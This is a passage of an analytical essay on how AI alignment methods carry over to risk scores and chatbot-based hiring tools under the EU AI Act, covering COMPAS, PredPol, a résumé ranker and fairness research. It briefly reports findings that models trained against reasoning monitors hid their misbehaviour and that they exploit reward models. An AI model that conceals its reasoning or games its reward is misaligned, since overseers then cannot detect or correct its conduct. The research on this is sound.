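Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or movements. Recital 42, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. It lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough on their own to justify such a prediction.

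The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It also excludes risk analysis that doesn't profile people, such as searching for drugs along known trafficking routes. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the provision does not prohibit all crime prediction.

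A tool like COMPAS would probably be legal but high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page lists court tools that estimate reoffending under entry 6(d). It reasons that verifiable facts already link a convict or detained suspect to a crime. But a fact that links Paul Zilly to the theft of a lawnmower is weak evidence of whether he will commit another crime. Once a case contains one such fact, much of the score can still come from the kinds of characteristics that the ban treats as insufficient. The ban therefore protects people the police have no reason to suspect more than it protects defendants.

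The Commission also reads the exception broadly in one of its examples, where a child goes missing and a system examines registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood, their movements and the children they abused earlier. The Commission treats this system as high-risk rather than banned because it uses past crimes and other verifiable facts. But those facts need not connect any particular offender to the disappearance, and a court might read the exception more narrowly.

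A system like Chicago's "heat list" could be illegal or legal in the EU, depending on what police used it to predict. A European force would probably break the law if it used such a list to predict that a man with no violent record would shoot someone. Predicting who would be shot, possibly from much of the same data, would be legal but high-risk under entry 6(a), which covers the risk of becoming a victim.

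PredPol would avoid both the ban and the high-risk duties, because those rules cover assessments of a person and PredPol's forecasts were for boxes on a map. The Commission confirms that entry 6(d) doesn't cover forecasts of where and when crimes will happen if they don't point to identifiable people. It doesn't cover scores for whole neighbourhoods either, unless they involve profiling. Entry 6(d) would apply if police used a system to predict which person in an area would offend.

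This follows from the wording, but it leaves a gap. Article 10's rule about outputs that influence later inputs describes a feedback loop, yet it doesn't apply to place-based policing, where researchers have studied such loops most closely. Residents of a flagged area may meet more police, but they have no individual assessment to contest and must rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

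### A résumé ranker built on a chatbot

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. Its engineers connect a general-purpose chatbot to the applications and write a prompt that includes the job description and the company's culture page. The chatbot scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and recruiters read the top 200. Once the high-risk rules apply, they will divide the duties as follows.

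| Who | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation, information for customers, copyright policy, summary of training data | 53 |
| Model developer, if the model has systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 55 |
| Retailer, as provider of the ranker | Risk management, data checks, records, oversight, accuracy, registration | 9–17, 49 |
| Retailer, as user of the ranker | Competent overseers, relevant input data, monitoring, notice to applicants | 26 |

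The retailer becomes a provider even though it trained no model. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, Article 25(1)(c) applies the provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. On that wording, an employer could also become a provider if a recruiter pastes résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking. If the retailer bought a finished ranking tool instead, the seller would be the provider, unless the retailer put its own name on the product or substantially modified it.

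The chatbot's developer must then help the retailer by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and giving it technical access for testing. However, the developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service could therefore leave the retailer with all the provider's duties and much less help. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, with no such exception. It is unclear how the two rules interact.

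Article 10 is also hard to apply here. The retailer can check the résumés it uses for testing, but it can't inspect the text the chatbot was trained on. The developer's public summary is unlikely to reveal how rarely disability appears in its safety examples. Article 10 covers only the test data when a system is developed without training, but it is unclear whether this helps a retailer that uses a model someone else trained.

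For now, among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor, so the retailer would assess its own ranker. It could start with paired tests on invented résumés, which would show whether a name changes a score, but not what share of the retailer's real disabled applicants reach the top 200. If synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, Article 4a allows a provider to use sensitive data, such as race or health, to look for bias under strict safeguards.

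The retailer can learn little about any of this from the developer's safety tests. Under a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, developers of the most capable models always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model could do well in all four assessments and still mark down applicants with career gaps.

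Tests for discrimination would be more relevant, but the developer would have run them without the retailer's prompt, culture page and cut-off. Karvonen and Marks found that such additions can bring out a bias that a short prompt doesn't reveal. A bad result from the developer is more useful than a good one, because if a model penalises disabled candidates in a simple test, the retailer has a strong reason to look for the same penalty in its ranker. The retailer would also need to test again whenever the developer replaced the model.

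### The calendar after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk AI systems in hiring, policing and courts were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them by 16 months.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on crime prediction |
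| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, policing and courts |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
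| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Without a standard, the retailer would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and might have to redo expensive work later.

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes the deal as the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. The National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. There is a good case for delaying the duties on accuracy and data quality, because companies need technical detail to meet them. The case is much weaker for some other duties, such as telling job applicants that an employer uses AI to help decide about them, which requires no technical standard.

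The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could launch a ranker that November and keep selling the same design. A conventional scoring model could stay the same for years, but a ranker built on a chatbot may not stay exempt for long, since developers retire old models and replacing one would probably count as a significant change. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

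In the meantime, model developers have duties under the Act, the ban on crime prediction is in force, and EU equality and data protection law covers employers whether or not they use AI. Article 4 requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did not delay it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a rejected applicant probably can't use this right before then.

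FPF reported that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them. FPF gives August 2025 as the date the bans became enforceable, while a 2026 European Commission review gives August 2026. Both dates have a basis in the Act, because its rules on fines started in August 2025 and its rules on market surveillance in August 2026.

### The European Parliament's archive

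In October 2024, Anthropic announced that the European Parliament was using Claude to answer questions about its archives. Smart and colleagues present this as a case of a public body accepting a claim of value alignment as evidence of legal compliance. They write that the Parliament chose Claude based on Anthropic's claim about Constitutional AI, which nobody had independently evaluated. They cite a 2025 work by Kris Shrishak, one of their co-authors.

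*How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), quotes European Parliament documents that support part of this. One passage describes the constitutional approach as ensuring that answers respect the values of the UN's human rights declaration. Another cites the approach as protection against improper processing of personal data, and adds: "The Claude models are specifically trained to respect privacy." ICCL reports that the Parliament did not carry out a data protection impact assessment. The Parliament also had no contract with Anthropic, because it used Claude through the European Commission's contract with Amazon.

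The Parliament tested the model with thirty questions in French. ICCL criticises Claude for answering "Robert Schuman 7" when asked for the first president of the European Commission, but elsewhere describes the answer as naming the first president of the Parliament. Schuman led the Parliament's assembly from 1958, so it is hard to tell how serious the mistake was.

The other accounts are mostly about access. The European Parliament describes the tool as a way to democratise knowledge of its history. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* reports that the tool, which covers 2.1 million documents, cut search and analysis time by 80%. An Anthropic case-study sheet, though, credits the constitutional principles with helping to maintain "security and trustworthiness".

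Smart and colleagues go too far when they generalise from this case to "governments". The case is also weak evidence about compliance with the AI Act, since searching an archive isn't on the high-risk list and none of the Act's duties applied in October 2024. Their point is stronger for data protection. A model trained to respect privacy may refuse to reveal someone's address, but its training can't establish whether an institution has a lawful reason to process the data, or how long it may keep them. ICCL quotes only selected passages, so the Parliament may have had other reasons too, but in the passage on personal data the Parliament's staff answered a legal question by describing how Anthropic trained the model. The retailer would make the same mistake if it cited Claude's constitution instead of testing its own ranker for bias.

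## What carries over and what does not

How much we can learn about a later decision from the work done on a model depends on the alignment method and the kind of system that makes the decision. The table compares six methods for both a fitted risk score, such as COMPAS, and a language model that itself makes decisions about people.

| Method | Fitted risk score | Language model that decides | Main evidence |
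|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Only on the criteria and the cost of errors | Yes, but unevenly | Nobody can judge a single score by looking at it. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 described Black people more favourably than GPT-3 did, but not speakers of the dialect. |
| Written principles | No | Yes, but unreliably | A weighted sum can't read. Instructions narrowed Claude 2.0's gaps in Tamkin and colleagues' test, but Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to about 12 points despite such instructions. |
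| Paired tests and red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Swapping one phrase would have exposed Amazon's penalty for "women's". Changing the dialect exposed a bias that naming the group did not. |
| Activation editing | No, but similar methods exist | Yes, with access to the activations | Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps in open models to below 2.5 points. |
| Inspection of written reasoning | No | Hardly | A score comes with no reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning behind biased decisions. |
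| Human oversight | Yes, weakly | Yes, weakly | The Dane County judge avoided needless bail that the tool would have imposed. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed biased advice almost completely. |

Only testing and human oversight work for both chatbots and these decision systems, and neither began with chatbots. Researchers studying hiring sent employers paired applications long before chatbots were used to read applications, and alignment researchers borrowed the method from them.

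*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes older methods that resemble activation editing, which alter a classifier's training data to stop it from making unfair decisions. Someone could also apply Karvonen and Marks's formula to defendants' files, shifting each one along the line between two racial groups' averages until it lies at the midpoint. If the score is a weighted sum, both groups would then have the same average score. But a calibrated score's average for a group equals that group's rate of new arrests, and in Broward County those rates differed. The edited scores would therefore be wrong about arrests for at least one group, and whether they would predict crimes better depends on how biased the arrests are. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem because they compared identical résumés, for which the results should be the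 same for both groups.

An employer might also train a model until its explanations never mention race. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning encouraged it to hide misbehaviour. Such training could stop the model from mentioning race without removing its racial preference.

### Three axes and a puzzle

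Concepts move between the two kinds of system more easily than methods do. LaCroix argues that misalignment has the same structure wherever a person hands a task to a machine. The argument starts from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, and can't fully observe what the agent does. Even an agent who shares the principal's goals may then do something the principal doesn't want. For AI, LaCroix describes three axes of misalignment:

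- objectives, or how well the system's formal goal captures what the principal wants
- information, or how well people can observe and check the system
- principals, or whose aims count, including those of people who never chose the system

An institution can fix one of these problems without fixing the others. In Zhang and Coston's child-welfare task, full instructions corrected the objective, but a family with a high score would still have had no say in that objective and no way to check the score. The same three questions apply if the agency replaces the fitted model with a chatbot, which is a good reason to use LaCroix's framework for both systems.

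Narrow systems are a puzzle for the framework. LaCroix's "scaling hypothesis" holds that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general, is deployed more widely and affects a more diverse set of people. The example of success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow task and few direct stakeholders. Predictive policing is also narrow, since PredPol used only the type, place and time of each crime, yet it is LaCroix's main example of failure.

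Generality is only one of the three factors, so the hypothesis can explain part of this. Almost sixty cities used PredPol, and police, victims and residents wanted different things from it. But the feedback loop can arise without wide use or conflicting aims. Ensign and colleagues' urn model has a single agreed goal, and one district can still end up with every patrol.

A better explanation is that people can check AlphaFold's answers independently. A laboratory can measure a protein's structure, and the prediction doesn't change the protein. A patrol forecast changes which crimes the police record, so the department can no longer check the forecast independently. LaCroix does credit AlphaFold's success partly to an objective that is easy to formalise, and the objectives and information axes cover the problem with police records, but the scaling hypothesis leaves it out. Narrow systems are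 probably easier to align only when someone can measure the outcome independently of the system's decisions. By that standard, a chatbot writing a covering letter is easier to align than a risk score used for bail decisions, although the chatbot is far more general.

*Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) quotes a claim by Zhi-Xuan and others that training on rewards suits only systems with local uses, where a reward function can summarise the values at stake. The same difficulty affects this claim, even for a bail score in one county, which looks like an ideal case. ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS disagreed about what fairness meant for a single score in a single county, and no reward function could have satisfied both.

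LaCroix also assumes that an artificial agent has no values except those that people program into it. This describes a fitted score well, because its builders start with the task, but a chatbot already has preferences from earlier training. The aligned models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested favoured women, though no employer had asked them to. The framework can account for this by counting the chatbot's developer and its raters as additional principals. An employer would then have to reconcile more people's aims when using a chatbot than when using a scoring model for the same job.

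### Moving a fix to a new setting

Systems that share a problem may need different solutions. Selbst and colleagues warn of a "portability trap", in which designers take a solution from one social setting and apply it in another where it misleads or does harm. Programmers are taught to value reusable code, and the same learning algorithm can sort defendants, borrowers or job applicants, so it is natural to want a reusable fairness component too.

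Selbst and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity.

Fairness code can fail in a similar way. In court, code that equalises false positive rates spreads the risk of wrongful detention evenly. On a résumé screen, a positive result usually means an interview. The same code would equalise the chance that unsuitable people get interviews, while the suitable people whom the screen rejects are false negatives, which the code ignores. (Selbst and colleagues use this contrast too, although one of their sentences about résumés has the two errors the wrong way round.)

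A risk score can also mislead judges when it moves from one court to another. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment built it from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that some places using it have less than a tenth of the rate of new violent crime found in those cases. Suppose a flag means a 20% chance of violence in the original data, which is odds of 1 to 4. If violence is ten times rarer in a new county and the tool separates people equally well, the odds fall to roughly 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. A judge who detained everyone flagged there would hold about 41 people for each one who would have been violent, compared with five in the original data.

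Judges also respond differently to risk scores in different places. A vendor may guarantee that its thresholds keep the racial disparity below some limit, but Selbst and colleagues point out that the guarantee may fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research on Kentucky, where risk assessment helped white defendants more than Black ones. The researchers attributed this to judges in rural, mostly white counties responding more strongly.

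Some ideas and methods can be borrowed despite the portability argument. Selbst and colleagues themselves apply an idea about generators to courtrooms. A paired test works on almost any system that reads a file, and Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over to college names. An institution that borrows a paired test has to run it again, because the earlier result came from a different setting. Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers treat at least one human or institutional element as part of the system they evaluate. For example, an employer could test a résumé ranker and a recruiter together, using the real cut-off.

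### The case against predicting individuals

Some researchers think many of these systems should not exist unless their makers can justify them. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues call a system "predictive optimization" if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but PredPol doesn't because it forecasts crime in places. A model that copies recruiters' past choices doesn't fit either, because it predicts no later outcome.

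They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and the hiring assessments sold by the company HireVue. For each one they looked for seven flaws:

1. An accurate prediction leads to a bad decision.
2. The proxy misses the target.
3. The training data don't match the people whom the system scores.
4. People's lives are too hard to predict.
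5. The errors fall unequally on different groups.
6. People can't properly contest their scores.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They report at least partial evidence for every flaw in every system. They conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer shows otherwise.

Better objectives would help fix a bad proxy, but they wouldn't make people's lives much more predictable. Dressel and Farid found that a simple model using two facts about a defendant predicted new arrests nearly as well as COMPAS. Much of what determines whether someone is arrested again probably isn't in the file or hasn't happened yet.

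A better objective also doesn't reduce the work of contesting a score. Suppose a retailer uses software to reject 1,800 of 2,000 applications and saves five minutes on each rejection, or 150 hours. If a fifth of the rejected applicants appeal and a proper review takes 25 minutes, the reviews also take 150 hours. An employer that wants to keep the time saved has a reason to make appeals difficult, even if it chose the objective well.

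The seventh flaw resembles the way a chatbot can learn to exploit its reward model, except that here the people being scored do the exploiting. Job applicants, for example, learn to get past a screening tool by filling their résumés with words from the job advertisement. A proposed American score for allocating kidneys would have had a worse effect, giving patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant. Retraining the model can't remove such incentives as long as people know roughly what it rewards.

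Defenders of prediction have two main replies. Jon Kleinberg and others argue that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues answer that they found no such case among the systems they examined, since bail and loan terms can affect whether people reoffend or repay. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction by comparing it with ordinary bureaucratic rules, which are often crude and rarely tested. That is fair, but officials could also test their rules, and a simple formula that a clerk can work out by hand often predicts about as well as machine learning.

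The evidence from the eight systems is also less complete than the total of 56 findings suggests. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues chose systems that had serious consequences and enough documentation to criticise. All seven findings about the life insurance tool rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which can include evidence about a similar product. The findings show that the flaws are common, but not that they outweigh the benefits in every case. For example, companies that used the job test studied by Hoffman, Kahn and Li hired people who stayed longer.

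Wang, Kapoor and colleagues can accept that result, because it is the kind of evidence they want developers to produce. Coston and colleagues also want institutions to question whether a predictive tool is justified, but they propose questions about validity rather than a presumption against the whole category. The difference matters most when there is no evidence either way. The presumption would stop an employer from using an untested tool, while a case-by-case review might let the employer use it until someone proved harm. The presumption seems right for bail, where a mistake can put a harmless person in jail. It is harder to defend for a low-stakes use such as choosing who sees a holiday advertisement, for which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would ask for much less justification.

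They also suggest alternatives, though none is easy. An institution could use simpler rules, expand whatever is scarce or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery would suit some jobs and college places, but they doubt that it would suit bail. Narayanan, one of the four authors, has since recommended combining machine learning with methods that estimate what an intervention would change, and points to Liu and colleagues for an overview. A college using this approach would look for students who would stay enrolled if tutored, and would not tutor a student who is leaving to start a company.

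A chatbot that ranks résumés falls outside the definition because nobody trained it to predict a future outcome, but that doesn't make it easier to justify. An employer can ask the builder of a scoring model what it predicts and dispute that choice, whereas a chatbot may give an applicant 74 out of 100 without any stated outcome behind the score.

### Sound parts and a faulty whole

Other researchers start with the institution. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) write that the goal is a fair or just system of people and technology, which perfectly aligned software doesn't guarantee. They recommend mapping the whole chain of decisions, which in criminal justice runs from patrols and bail to sentencing and parole. A court that examines only its bail score may miss a bias that entered the records when police chose where to patrol.

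They also describe a child-welfare agency that gave its caseworkers a more accurate tool for flagging high-risk cases. The caseworkers overrode it more often than seemed justified, and nobody yet knew why. An institution that looks at the whole chain can change how staff use the tool, or compensate people the tool has harmed, instead of only trying to perfect the software.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) go further and question the institution's own goals. A system may do exactly what its operator wants and still harm others if the operator wants the wrong thing. In their example, a user's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" for a social media platform and "quarterly revenue" for its investors. In hiring, an applicant's ability could similarly become a match score, then a shorter time to fill the post and finally a lower cost per hire.

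Edelman and colleagues think that neither preferences nor written principles represent values well enough to prevent this. A preference doesn't include the reason for it, so a recruiter's choice looks the same whether it reflects sound judgment or prejudice. Written principles are often too vague for new kinds of cases. The researchers want models that represent what people value, why they value it and which norms they share, but they describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, so an employer can't buy such a model and test it.

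Großmann makes the most general version of the institutional argument, that alignment does not "compose", meaning that systems that each behave acceptably can produce a bad result together. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all suitable applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one suitable applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and cut-off, half of the suitable applicants are rejected by all ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing the employers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

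The Public Safety Assessment shifted judges' decisions in opposite directions in Dane County and Utah. A description of the software alone would not have predicted this difference, which is some of the best evidence for institutional accounts.

However, looking at the institution can distract from faults that are plainly in the software. Amazon's engineers could find and remove the penalty for the word "women's" without studying how the company worked. Großmann concedes that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Much of the argument that alignment is unsolvable concerns guarantees that hold in every situation, but a court needs less, such as evidence that a tool improves on that court's current decisions. Großmann replies that rare failures add up. A fault affecting one in 1,000 of the applications that went through Workday's software in 2024 would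 have affected about 356,000.

Some philosophers hope to work around disagreements about values by having people agree on a fair process for setting a system's goals. LaCroix replies that an agreed process can still leave a bad proxy and hidden errors in place. For example, even if residents agreed on which crimes a forecast should cover, the data would still lack the crimes that nobody had recorded.

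### Two research communities

Separate groups of researchers developed many of these arguments. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve computer science conferences, then used keywords and a language model to select those on AI safety, which includes most alignment research, or AI ethics, which includes most fairness research. Only 9.5% of the 6,442 selected papers contained keywords from both fields.

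Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, more than chance would produce. The links between the fields depended on few people. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

The 83.1% depends on how Roytburg and Miller classified authors with papers in both fields, who made up about half of the authors in this part of the analysis. Every collaboration across the divide involves such an author, because anyone who writes a paper with someone from the other field then has a paper in that field. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals in law, economics and criminology, which publish much of the work on courts and policing.

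Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider noisier, so their data don't measure how often researchers in one field cite the other. Some researchers clearly do cite across fields. Großmann draws on both Selbst and colleagues' traps and Ensign and colleagues' urn model, and LaCroix presented the three axes at a conference best known for research on fairness.

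The two fields also have reasons to distrust each other. Critics of safety research say its concern with future catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Critics of ethics research say calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The experiments on résumés and dialect partly address both complaints, since they study present harms with methods an engineer can repeat.

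### What people lose when transfer fails

One risk is false assurance. Narayanan writes that vendors of hiring software use bias audits as a selling point, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Retorio, a video-interview tool, gave the same recording a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate. A chatbot's good safety record can falsely reassure an employer in the same way.

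Selbst and colleagues warn that calling a piece of code "fair" encourages other people to reuse it without asking what made it fair. Calling a model "aligned" carries a similar risk, because the word leaves out whom the developer aligned it with and for what task.

People also lose the chance to find and correct mistakes about themselves. In 2013 the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues report that it led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and that the parents couldn't correct the decisions. The scandal brought down the Dutch government. In the United States, errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants couldn't challenge the information behind the scores.

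Human oversight is supposed to catch such errors, but Narayanan describes a pattern in which vendors sell full automation and then, when something goes wrong, point to fine print requiring a person to make the final decision. Employers use automated assessments mostly for lower-paid work, such as shops and call centres, and seldom for the psychologists and engineers who build them. The usual fairness measures compare groups assessed by the same tool, so they don't show that poorer applicants face these tools far more often.

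Finally, researchers and developers spend time rediscovering what others already knew. Studies of hiring and credit had shown that deleting a person's race from a file leaves other clues to it. Developers later trained chatbots to avoid open prejudice, but a bias against dialect remained. Statisticians had published corrections for decision dependency by 2019, but in 2026 the newer language models that Zhang and Coston tested still usually left them out of child-welfare code unless the prompt gave some guidance.

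Police departments could also learn from alignment research. Alignment researchers expect a model to exploit any weakness in its reward, so they look for such weaknesses before release. A police department could similarly ask, before sending out patrols based on a forecast, how the forecast could appear to succeed while the crime records became less reliable. PredPol had been on sale for about four years when Lum and Isaac published their simulation of that failure.
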